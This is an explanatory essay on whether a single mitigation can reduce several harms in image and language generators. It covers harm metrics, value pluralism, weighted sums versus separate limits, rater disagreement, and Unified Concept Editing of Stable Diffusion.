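# Whether One Mitigation Method Can Address Several Distinct Harms in Generative Models

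## What the harms are and what "one method" could mean

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video after training on very large datasets. Much of this data comes from the open web, so it includes pornography, abuse, stereotypes, personal records and copyrighted art, and a trained model can reproduce any of these. Developers respond with mitigations, which are changes to a model's data, weights, sampling, inputs or outputs meant to reduce a harm. A mitigation is usually designed for one harm category, a named kind of harm such as sexual content or privacy leakage. But one model often has several of these problems, which raises the question of whether one mitigation can reduce several harms or each harm needs its own.

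Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, illustrates several distinct harms. If the prompt contains an artist's name, the pictures tend to imitate that artist's style, and artists have sued over this. If the prompt asks for a doctor, most of the pictures show men. Some prompts also produce nudity. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) measured the gender imbalance in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. They compared the gender mix with a 50–50 target using Δ = |p_desired − p_actual| / p_desired, so that 0 means an even split and 1 means that one gender never appears. Doctors scored 0.78, or about 89 men in every 100 pictures. They note that earlier researchers had treated bias, copied style and offensive content as separate problems, although the same model had all three.

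The most obvious candidate for a single fix is a filter that checks each finished picture and blocks the bad ones. It would catch much of the nudity, but it would not stop a model from drawing doctors mostly as men, because no single picture of a male doctor is objectionable. It also could not recognize a copied style without some of the artist's work to compare against.

### How the harms differ, and what it takes to measure them

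Some harms occur within a single output. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls these instance harms and gives a slur as an example. Nudity and gore in images are similar. The natural measure is a harmful rate, the share of outputs that a classifier (a second model that sorts content into categories) flags as harmful. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations in nine policy categories and counted the violating images that got past every safeguard. For one of the two models in the release, the rate was 1.09% overall and 0.52% for sexual content. Because the prompts were deliberately hostile, these rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

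Even here, how much text a judge needs to see is not always obvious. Rauh and colleagues give the example of someone who has launched some buggy experiments and wants to kill them all. Read alone, the second half looks like a threat against people. A rate of harmful outputs also needs a second measure beside it, because a model that refuses everything would score zero. OpenAI therefore also tracks over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both measures on 364 test cases about erotic content. Adding the chat model's own refusals to the other safeguards raised the safety score from 0.971 to 0.979 but lowered the score for fulfilling acceptable requests from 0.912 to 0.884.

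Stereotyping is what Rauh and colleagues call a distributional harm, one that shows only across many outputs. A model that makes nearly all doctors male may be harmful even though the single sentence "he was a doctor" is not. To measure stereotyping, a researcher therefore has to sample the same prompt repeatedly and compare the mix of outputs with a reference that somebody has to choose. An even split is a common choice, though OpenAI declines to name any balance as correct.

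OpenAI drew 20 samples per prompt from GPT-4o's image generator. For prompts about a single person, 79% of the figures were male, compared with 86% for the older DALL·E 3, and only 46% of the GPT-4o prompts produced more than one gender. OpenAI also computed Shannon entropy, which here runs from 0 (everyone alike) to 1 (an even mix), and got 0.27. A pooled 79–21 split would score about 0.74. The measured value is presumably lower because some prompts gave nearly all men and others nearly all women, which a pooled percentage doesn't show.

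Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, a benchmark for image generators, use both kinds of measure. For toxic and private content they report the share of safe images. For fairness they report the distance from a uniform mix,

D = (log n − H(P)) / log n,

where P is the observed distribution over n groups and H(P) is its entropy. A uniform mix scores 0, and a model that always draws the same group scores 1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets 0.002 for gender, which is almost perfect, whereas an 89–11 split like the one for doctors would get 0.50. The two findings need not conflict. Li and colleagues used neutral descriptions of people, and Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" gave 50% men while "successful person" gave 88%. The choice of prompts can make a distributional harm appear or vanish.

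To identify privacy leakage, a researcher needs the training data, because a generated portrait may be an invention or a near-copy of somebody's photograph, and the picture alone does not show which. Researchers call such copying memorization. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a search for it in which researchers generated 175 million images, looked for groups of nearly identical outputs, and compared these candidates with the training images. They found only 109 near-copies of training images. A copy can also be partial. *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) includes examples where only one region of the output matches a training image.

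This test is hard to apply to other models. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction attacks relied on aids such as known captions, a searchable training set or several specially trained models. In one, researchers trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images, and recovered 1,280 training images from about a million samples. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) covers only models with publicly known memorized prompts and matching training images, and lists equivalent benchmarks for newer generators as future work. Outsiders can hardly run this test on a commercial model whose training set is secret. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes filtering personal information out of the training data but includes no memorization test.

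The word "privacy" can also mislead. In T2ISafety, the privacy score covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property violations. The evaluator's only input is the image, so it cannot distinguish a leaked passport from an invented one.

Copied style requires yet another kind of comparison, because there is no single original to match. *DiffSim* (2024) gives the usual definition of artistic style, a set of global traits tied to an artist or movement, such as color, brushwork, composition and perspective. A measurement therefore has to test whether a picture is closer to one artist's work than to other artists' work. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) does this for 70 artists. The researchers generated ten images per artist with Stable Diffusion, collected real artwork through Google Images, and encoded everything with CLIP, a model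 that maps images and text to vectors in a common space. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real work was significantly closer to imitations of that artist than to imitations of the others. The test is lenient, since about 16 of 70 still passed when the researchers assigned the real images to artists at random, but 63 is far above that. CLIP presumably also picks up subject matter, so an artist who only paints ships may seem easier to imitate than she is. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) instead uses a style descriptor trained for this purpose on images labeled with their artists.

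It does not follow from any of this that each harm needs its own mitigation. Measurement happens at the output, and a mitigation can act much earlier. The words "doctor" and "nudity" and an artist's name all enter Stable Diffusion through the same weights, and an edit to those weights could in principle affect all three. (Value pluralism, the view that several values matter and do not reduce to one, supplies a separate argument for separate treatment.)

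### Three senses of "one method"

A claim that one method handles several harms can mean different things. The three names used here are working labels, not established terms.

In the weakest sense, "one method" means the same algorithm, run with a different target for each harm. For example, a company could further train one copy of a chatbot on refusals of hateful requests and another on refusals to reveal home addresses. The code would be the same, but the data and the resulting models would differ. If both work, the procedure is versatile, but nobody yet knows whether one model can have both behaviors.

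"Joint application" is a stronger claim, that a developer can treat several harms together in one deployed model. Gandikota and colleagues did this when they edited a single copy of Stable Diffusion to remove styles, balance professions and suppress nudity. Each harm may still keep its own target. To support a claim of joint application, researchers have to measure every harm in the same model, and preferably compare it with models that received only one of the treatments, since the fixes may interfere with each other.

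The strongest sense is "shared signal", where one direction, score or objective stands for all the harms at once. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to raise a single harmlessness score, with no separate term for hate, privacy or self-harm. Such a signal might extend to harms nobody listed, and a good way to test this is on a harm category that the developer left out when building the signal. However, the score can improve while one of the harms gets worse. A shared signal is especially poorly suited to distributional harms, because a score computed on one output at a time cannot detect a skewed mix of outputs.

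### How surveys sort the mitigations

Surveys mostly cover this work one risk at a time. In *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (large language models), Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) concluded that earlier surveys mainly cover a single dimension. Of the eleven entries in their table, eight concern one topic, such as privacy or hallucination, and three concern two. Their own survey is broader but still has separate sections on privacy, hallucination, values, toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). In *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models*, Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) also assess mitigations separately for misuse, privacy leakage and bias.

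Other surveys divide the field differently. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats to image generators into six risk groups but sorts countermeasures by what they do: content control, threat removal and privacy protection. According to the survey, one countermeasure may work against several risks, although threat removal is typically specific to one attack. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups mitigations by the part of the system where they act. It traces privacy leakage to the input stage, the model itself and the surrounding software, so a single harm may need several fixes. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) codes 372 studies by type of harm and counts some studies under several types because the categories overlap.

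A survey's organization is evidence of how researchers have divided their work, but only weak evidence of whether one method could address several harms, because researchers who study harms one at a time will rarely test such a method.

### How the models work

Most research on image generators concerns diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a portion of the predicted noise at each step until an image remains. Wei and colleagues write the training objective for a text-to-image model as minimizing the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the true noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction, z_t is a compressed version of the noisy image at step t, and c represents the prompt. Because generation takes many steps, a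 mitigation can be applied partway through.

A language model converts the words of the prompt into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Cross-attention layers then use these embeddings to shape the image. In each layer, two weight matrices turn each embedding c into a key, k = W_k c, and a value, v = W_v c. The layer also computes a query for each region of the partly generated image, and the match between that query and the keys determines how much of each word's value the region receives. W_k and W_v therefore largely determine how a word affects the image, so changing them can alter what "doctor" looks like in every picture.

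Classifier-free guidance makes the image follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)].

A larger weight w steers the image more strongly toward the prompt. The bracketed term is a direction in the space of predicted noise, and a developer can add other directions to the same sum, including one that points away from unwanted content.

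Some newer image generators work differently. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. A mitigation that acts on denoising steps has no direct counterpart in an autoregressive generator.

Language models are mostly autoregressive too. They assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding ones, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can examine these activations to see whether harmful and harmless requests produce different patterns, and can add a vector to them to change the output.

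After this basic training, developers adjust the model's behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of prompts with good answers, which may include refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between answers. As Cui and colleagues describe it, people rank several answers to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to give higher-ranked answers higher numerical scores, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

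Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale of the comparison. In effect the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline. In both RLHF and DPO a rater can mark one answer as better without recording whether it was less hateful, more careful with personal data or just clearer, so the mix of examples and the raters' instructions largely decide which harms the training covers.

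## Whether plural values call for separate mitigations

A rater who compares an insulting answer with one that reveals somebody's phone number has to prefer one of them. Many philosophers doubt that such comparisons always have a right answer. If some don't, developers might do better to give each harm its own mitigation than to address several harms with one objective.

### Value pluralism and incommensurability

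Value pluralists think that several things, such as liberty, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves. Monists think that only one thing is. For a monist about happiness, a leaked address and a degrading picture are both bad because they reduce happiness, so one could in principle add up the losses. A pluralist would count the first as a loss of privacy and the second as a loss of dignity, and there may be no way to add the two together.

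Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, did more than anyone to popularize pluralism. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) traces political theory to disagreement about the ends of life. In a passage from that lecture, available as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, he rejects as "demonstrably false" the belief that a single formula could harmonize all human ends. His essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal* goes further and argues that the values themselves conflict. For example, a government may have to limit some people's liberty to feed the hungry, and Berlin thinks every such choice may bring an irreparable loss.

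To say that two values conflict is a weaker claim than to say that they are incommensurable. Someone who wants both a large house and a short commute faces a conflict, but can usually say how many extra rooms would make up for an extra half hour on the train. Incommensurable values have no such exchange rate because they share no common unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin's account of pluralism has many ambiguities, which encouraged other philosophers to work on it.

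The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes between values that lack a common unit and values that cannot be compared. Suppose a safety team cannot rank model P, which sometimes leaks home addresses, against model Q, which sometimes draws degrading caricatures. If the two were equally bad, a slightly improved P, with one fewer leak, would be better than Q. But the team may find that pair just as hard to rank, in which case P and Q were not equally bad. Some philosophers infer that P and Q are incomparable. Chang argues that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

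Without a common unit for privacy and dignity, we can still compare some harms to them. For example, a model that leaks thousands of medical records is worse than one that once drew a rude cartoon.

### Pluralism in AI alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. There, "pluralism" mostly refers to differences between people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms:

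- An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political scientists' term for the range of publicly acceptable opinions.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some reference population does.

Asked whether a city should ban cars from its center, an Overton pluralistic model would set out the reasonable positions, and a steerable one could answer as a shopkeeper or a cyclist might. If 40% of residents favor a ban, a distributionally pluralistic model would favor it in 40% of its answers. Image generators fit these definitions less well, because a picture can usually show only one scene, while a written answer can list several positions.

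Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, meaning less likely to give answers in the same proportions as a population does. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with the public's, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. With US respondents as the reference, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B after alignment, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. It rose in almost every comparison they ran. These models are old, and Sorensen and colleagues call for larger tests.

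In a short talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) reports that she reviewed a range of projects in this area and found that many had no theory of what pluralism is. Without one, she argues, nobody can say why one approach is better than another. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates first-order choices, about what the values are and how to measure them, from second-order choices, about who has the authority to decide this and by what process. For an image generator, a first-order choice might be whether "sexual content" includes a nude painting in a museum. The second-order question is why the developer's answer should bind everyone else. She concludes that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism.

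Her talk gives no counts, but Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% never define or describe "values", 82% use preferences as a stand-in, and 87% rely on some form of utility maximization, which means choosing whatever scores highest on a single numerical measure of value. However, they collected the papers through citations of four influential works, most of them about learning from human preferences, so we would expect a high share of preference-based methods. They also tried to classify each paper as monist or pluralist, but pairs of annotators agreed only 54% of the time, so it is hard to say how monist the field is.

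### The argument for separate mitigations

A defender of separate mitigations could argue as follows:

1. Different harms set back different interests.
2. No common scale ranks these interests.
3. A single objective imposes a common scale.
4. So a single objective misrepresents the harms, and each harm should have its own mitigation.

The claim about different interests is mostly plausible. An artist may lose commissions when a model copies their style, a memorized photograph exposes the person in it, and images that underrepresent women among doctors affect women who may never use the model. But some of the usual harm categories cover more than one interest. "Sexual content" includes both a picture that offends its viewer and a fake nude of a real person, whose complaint is closer to one about privacy. If every interest needed its own mitigation, developers would have to split some of these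 categories.

Pluralists, unlike monists, deny that a common scale exists, but they can still make the easy comparisons, like the one between the medical records and the cartoon. So the scale is missing mainly where the harms are about equally serious.

Sorensen and colleagues use the term "commensurating function" for any rule that puts several objectives on a single scale by turning them into one number, and they note that most alignment techniques need one. They also concede that benchmarks built on trade-offs, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view that values cannot be traded off.

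The argument is weakest where it infers that plural ends require plural means, because one method can serve several ends. If a developer removes a website of leaked intimate photographs from the training data, this one action protects the people in the pictures, reduces nudity and prevents some copying, and the developer doesn't have to weigh privacy against decency. Berlin remarks that where people agree on ends, only technical questions about means remain. Similarly, once somebody has settled which harms to reduce and how far, the number of mechanisms needed seems to be a technical question.

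A single mechanism can also carry several separate limits. A training run could minimize the loss of general quality L(θ) over the model's weights θ, subject to

h₁(θ) ≤ b₁, h₂(θ) ≤ b₂, …, hₙ(θ) ≤ bₙ,

where each h measures one harm and each b is the most that the developer will accept. No term in this problem converts one harm into another. Safe RLHF and the Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette (MAP), two training methods for language models, both build limits into training.

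Work on Overton pluralism provides a parallel, since systems with the same plural aim use different numbers of models. Modular Pluralism combines a base model with several models that each represent a community, plus another that merges their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present the range of views by itself.

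### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Scalarization combines several objectives into one number, usually a weighted sum. Suppose a developer scores three versions of an image generator on sexual content and privacy leakage, where lower scores are better.

| Option | Sexual content | Privacy leakage | Equal-weight average | Larger of the two | At most 7 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | No |
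| B | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | No |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

With weight w on sexual content and 1 − w on privacy leakage, A scores 10(1 − w), B scores 10w and C always scores 6. At equal weights A and B both score 5, and at any other weights one of them scores lower. Minimizing the weighted sum therefore never selects C, although only C meets a limit of 7 on each harm.

C loses even though neither A nor B is a Pareto improvement on it. Sorensen and colleagues call one model a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, and A and B are each much worse than C on one harm. All three options are therefore on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot get better on one objective without getting worse on another. C loses because the straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies on the worse side of it. If C had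 scored (4, 4), it would have won for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

A developer can still use a single number and choose C by minimizing the larger of the two scores, because 6 is less than 10. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of functions for combining different people's utilities, ranging from the plain average to a rule based only on the worst-off person, and the same functions would work for harms. But taking the larger score assumes that 6 points of sexual content and 6 points of leakage are comparable, which the pluralist denies. Separate limits don't need this assumption, since one could be a percentage of pictures and the other a count of leaked records.

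The developer may also be able to beat C by sending half of all requests to A and half to B. If the scores are rates of harmful output, this gives an average rate of 5 for each harm, which is within the limits and better than C. But this only helps if the limits apply to the service as a whole, since neither A nor B meets them alone.

Setting limits does not remove the need for judgment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this objection to multi-objective methods generally. It argues that a system that acts has to settle on one point of the Pareto front, which takes an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision each time. This seems right. If the developer lowered both limits from 7 to 5, none of the three options would qualify, and relaxing the privacy limit first would show that the developer gave privacy lower priority. But separate mitigations have the same problem,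 because somebody has to set the strength of each one, and together they also put the deployed model at a single point. Plural values are therefore a reason to measure and limit each harm separately, but a developer can do both with one mitigation.

### Keeping metrics that conflict

Conflicts also arise within a single harm. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, discuss a well-known result about fairness, which in one version takes the form

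FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR).

A filter for hateful posts could treat two forums equally by two standards but still flag harmless posts more often on one of them. Suppose that on both forums, 80% of flagged posts are hateful (PPV = 0.8) and the filter misses 20% of hateful posts (FNR = 0.2). If half of the posts on the first forum are hateful (p = 0.5), the filter flags 20% of its harmless posts (FPR = 0.20). If a fifth of the posts on the second are hateful (p = 0.2), it flags 5% of the harmless ones (FPR = 0.05). A harmless post is therefore four times as likely to be flagged on the first forum.

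When fairness metrics conflict, the usual response is to pick one. Dai and Xiao would rather keep them all and optimize them together, which they claim has three benefits.

One argument Dai and Xiao make is based on normative pluralism: each metric expresses a moral stance, so dropping a metric leaves the people who hold that stance unrepresented. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favor equity, while people from collectivist cultures tended to favor equality and need. This is a decent reason to report several metrics, although it doesn't show that any social group favors the particular formulas researchers use. Dai and Xiao also acknowledge the objection that their argument supports using diverse metrics rather than inconsistent ones. They reply that in practice a diverse set will nearly always be inconsistent.

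Another claimed benefit is epistemological completeness. The argument starts with Wittgenstein's observation that games share no single defining feature but resemble each other in overlapping ways. If fairness is like this, any one formula captures only part of it. That seems a good reason to measure fairness in several ways, but it does little to settle whether to train on all the measures at once, and some of them might be redundant or bad.

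The claim about the remaining benefit, implicit regularization, is empirical and has the weakest support. Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data, and Dai and Xiao think that conflicting objectives have this effect. They cite PCGrad, an algorithm that improved an image-labeling score by 2.3 points in joint training. However, PCGrad removes conflict between the objectives' updates, so the gain may come from less conflict. A medical imaging example fits better. Adding a privacy objective lowered accuracy on the original test set by 2% but raised it by 5% on data from an outside hospital. They also give an example about text classification, but the source they cite for it, a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, has a case study on credit scores. None of these examples involves a generative model.

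Dai and Xiao write joint optimization as a weighted sum of losses, which would never select option C. In practice, though, they recommend a tolerance range for each metric, which is closer to setting separate limits. They cite Bell and colleagues, who studied 18 real datasets and found many models that nearly satisfied several incompatible fairness definitions when small gaps were allowed. So even if no model can satisfy every metric exactly, one method may still be able to reduce several harms to tolerable levels.

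### When people disagree about the same image

Everyone could accept the scores for A, B and C and still find it hard to choose between them, because the harms conflict. Even a developer deciding alone would face this conflict. People can also disagree about a single harm, such as whether a picture is offensive at all. Iason Gabriel is concerned with this kind of disagreement in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), where he argues that building AI around one moral doctrine would impose it on people who reasonably believe something else.

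Sorensen and colleagues describe benchmarks that combine several objectives and benchmarks that combine several people's ratings. The two are easy to confuse because both can reduce a list of numbers to one. But combining people's ratings requires deciding whose ratings count and how much, and using a separate mitigation for each harm would not settle that.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured how far people disagree about the harmfulness of generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 prompt-image pairs, of which 450 involve bias, 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The main analysis included 637 of these people. Each person scored about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the pair and once for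 how harmful they thought others would find it. The paper gives the number of responses as both 35,164 and 31,980. The smaller figure matches 637 people scoring about 50 pairs each, so the larger one presumably includes people who failed the attention checks.

Overall agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet the average differences between groups were small. The probability that a random woman gave a higher harm score than a random man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations. The gaps for gender and ethnicity were even smaller when people judged the harm to others.

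Combinations of traits mattered somewhat more than single traits. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The youngest generation as a whole scored about 1.03, but its Black members scored about 1.38. Most ratios were close to 1, which suggests that much of the disagreement is between members of the same group. If so, tailoring mitigations to demographic groups would miss much of it.

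Small average differences can change a verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings per pair from one group and five from everyone else. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that the other raters would probably have passed, or 5 to 6% of all bias pairs. These figures probably overstate disagreement about ordinary images, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters were split.

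DIVE also compares its diverse raters' scores with those of trained policy raters and two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three judged 68% of the bias pairs safe, compared with 38% of the explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones. Measured against the diverse raters' most common score, all three missed bias especially often. A mitigation that relied on such a safe-or-unsafe label could reduce explicit images but leave much of the bias in place. Rastogi and colleagues did not have the policy raters' demographics, so they cannot tell whether training or background explains why the policy raters and diverse raters differed.

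One way to handle disagreement is to have a single system respond differently to different people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalized reward models among the methods for doing this. Rastogi and colleagues tried a simpler method: they prompted a small language model to rate images as a member of a given group would. Its average correlation with the group's real ratings rose from 0.024 to about 0.23, which is still poor.

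People who share a value may picture it differently. One person may think of success as a promotion and another as winning a race. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied which versions image generators draw. The researchers took 70 values, wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each ("a successful person", "an unsuccessful person"), and generated 50 images per prompt with each of four models, 28,000 in all. Another model described each image, and they grouped the descriptions into 121 recurring scenes within 56 broader situations, such as office work.

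Variety was measured by the effective number of scenes, N = 1 / Σπ², where π is the share of images in each scene. Fifty images spread evenly over five scenes give 5, and fifty in one scene give 1. The positive prompts averaged 4.69 scenes and 3.50 situations. For success, 62.8% of the pictures showed a man in a suit at an office desk. In an earlier study, people listed situations in which each value mattered to them, and their answers gave an effective number of 15.20 situations, compared with 3.46 for the models. The comparison is rough because listing situations in words is a different task from drawing one.

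The pictures also tended to show people alone, with a single person in 89% of the positive ones. The wording "a person" explains only part of this, because the share of solitary figures fell only from 90.4% to 78.4% when the researchers asked instead for an image representing the value.

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues then tried to increase variety for the 20 values whose images varied least. For each value, they had a language model write 20 scenes of kinds the generator rarely drew, such as people of different ages celebrating at home for "success". They either added a scene to the prompt or used it to shift the prompt's numerical representation. For the generator FLUX.2, the effective number of scenes rose from 3.30 to 18.7 with added text and 21.5 with the shift. Some of this increase came from the study's design, because 40 of the 50 images in each new set came from 20 different descriptions.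 Ratings of visual quality barely changed for FLUX.2 but fell from 5.41 to about 4.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The approach is one method only in the "same algorithm" sense. The researchers did not test whether the added scenes changed the rate of explicit or violent images.

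## Changing an image generator to cover bias, copied styles and unsafe content

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion, rewrites part of the image generator itself rather than adding scenes to the prompt. It aims to handle bias, copied styles and unsafe content in one model. The researchers edited a finished model because retraining is expensive and cleaning the training data can create new problems, such as biases introduced by removing toxic content. An edit is also harder to undo than a filter on finished pictures, which anyone who has downloaded the model can switch off.

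### How UCE edits a model

UCE changes only the cross-attention matrices W_k and W_v, which turn words into the keys and values that shape the image. It treats both in the same way, so W can stand for either. The developer writes two lists: E, the concepts to edit, such as "nudity", and P, the concepts to protect, such as the names of other artists. Each concept in E also gets a target v\*, the output that the matrix should produce for it from now on. UCE then finds the W that minimizes

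Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²,

where each c is a text embedding and W_old is the original matrix. The sum over E is small when the edited concepts produce their targets, and the sum over P is small when the protected concepts produce what they did before.

Because every term is a square, the best W follows from a formula, without any training run. Setting the derivative to zero gives

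W (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ) = Σ_E v_i\* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ,

and multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of the bracket gives W. The whole calculation takes less than a minute. The inverse only exists if the listed embeddings span the entire embedding space, which short lists don't. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add one more preservation term for each coordinate axis. These terms guarantee an inverse and also hold the matrix closer to its old values. With the axis terms alone and no protected concepts, UCE becomes TIME, an earlier method for editing image generators.

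A small example shows how the two sums compete. Suppose that embeddings and weights are single numbers and the old weight is 1. An edited concept has embedding 1 and target 0. A protected concept has embedding 0.5, so its target is its old output, 0.5. The formula gives

W = (0 · 1 + 1 · 0.5 · 0.5) / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

The edited concept now produces 0.2 instead of 0, and the protected concept produces 0.1 instead of 0.5, so UCE meets neither target. Protecting more concepts preserves them better but weakens the edit. With ten protected concepts at 0.5, W rises to 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71, which restores most of the unwanted concept.

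The conflict is this severe because both concepts depend on the same single weight. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room to satisfy both targets. In two dimensions, let the old weights be (1, 1), the edited concept (1, 0) with target 0, and the protected concept (0.6, 0.8), whose old output is 1.4. The weights (0, 1.75) meet both targets exactly. But a concept at (0, 1), which was neither edited nor protected, now produces 1.75 instead of 1. Developers therefore also need to test such concepts, because an edit can meet all its targets and still distort them.

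### Different targets for different harms

The formula is the same for every harm, but the developer has to choose the targets, and these differ:

| Edit | Example | Target v\* |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | An artist's name | W_old c for a general word such as "art" |
| Moderating | "nudity" | W_old c for the empty prompt |
| Debiasing | "doctor" | W_old (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …) |

Erasing an artist's style and moderating unsafe content are the same operation with different replacement text. After the edit, a prompt with an artist's name should produce generic art, and the word "nudity" should have almost no effect.

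Debiasing is harder because "doctor" still has to produce doctors. Here a₁ and a₂ are the embeddings of attributes such as "female" and "male", and the α values set how far the word moves toward each. Nobody can read the right values off the formula, so UCE searches for them:

1. The developer picks the attributes and the desired ratios, for example half women and half men.
2. The program generates test images for each profession, and CLIP classifies the people in them.
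3. If all of a profession's ratios are within 0.05 of the goal, the program moves it from the edit list to the protected list.
4. For the remaining professions, the program adjusts each α in proportion to the gap and recomputes the matrices.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the edit list is empty.

The protected list matters because editing one profession can change another. Gandikota and colleagues note that making the generator show doctors as female might also make it show teachers as female.

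The loop allows UCE to treat a distributional harm. The edit shifts the word "doctor" by the same amount every time, and the random starting noise presumably determines which pictures show a woman, so the loop has to count them over repeated samples. Erasing a style needs no ratios, classifier or repeated sampling. UCE is therefore one method in the "same algorithm" sense described earlier, but it has no shared signal. Nothing in the equation represents harm in general, and it would restore nudity just as readily if somebody entered the opposite target.

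### How many styles one model can lose

Gandikota and colleagues tested the limits of the method on 1,000 artists. They erased n styles, protected the remaining 1,000 − n, and had the edited model illustrate captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. They used three measures. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and higher is better. LPIPS measures how different a picture looks from the one the original model generated from the same caption and starting noise.

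| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

Erasing 100 styles barely changes the FID but slightly lowers the CLIP score. At 500, the FID is about five times the original, and the pictures match their captions much less well. These captions describe everyday scenes, so the damage extends beyond art. In sample pictures, the styles of artists on neither list began to change after about 300 erasures.

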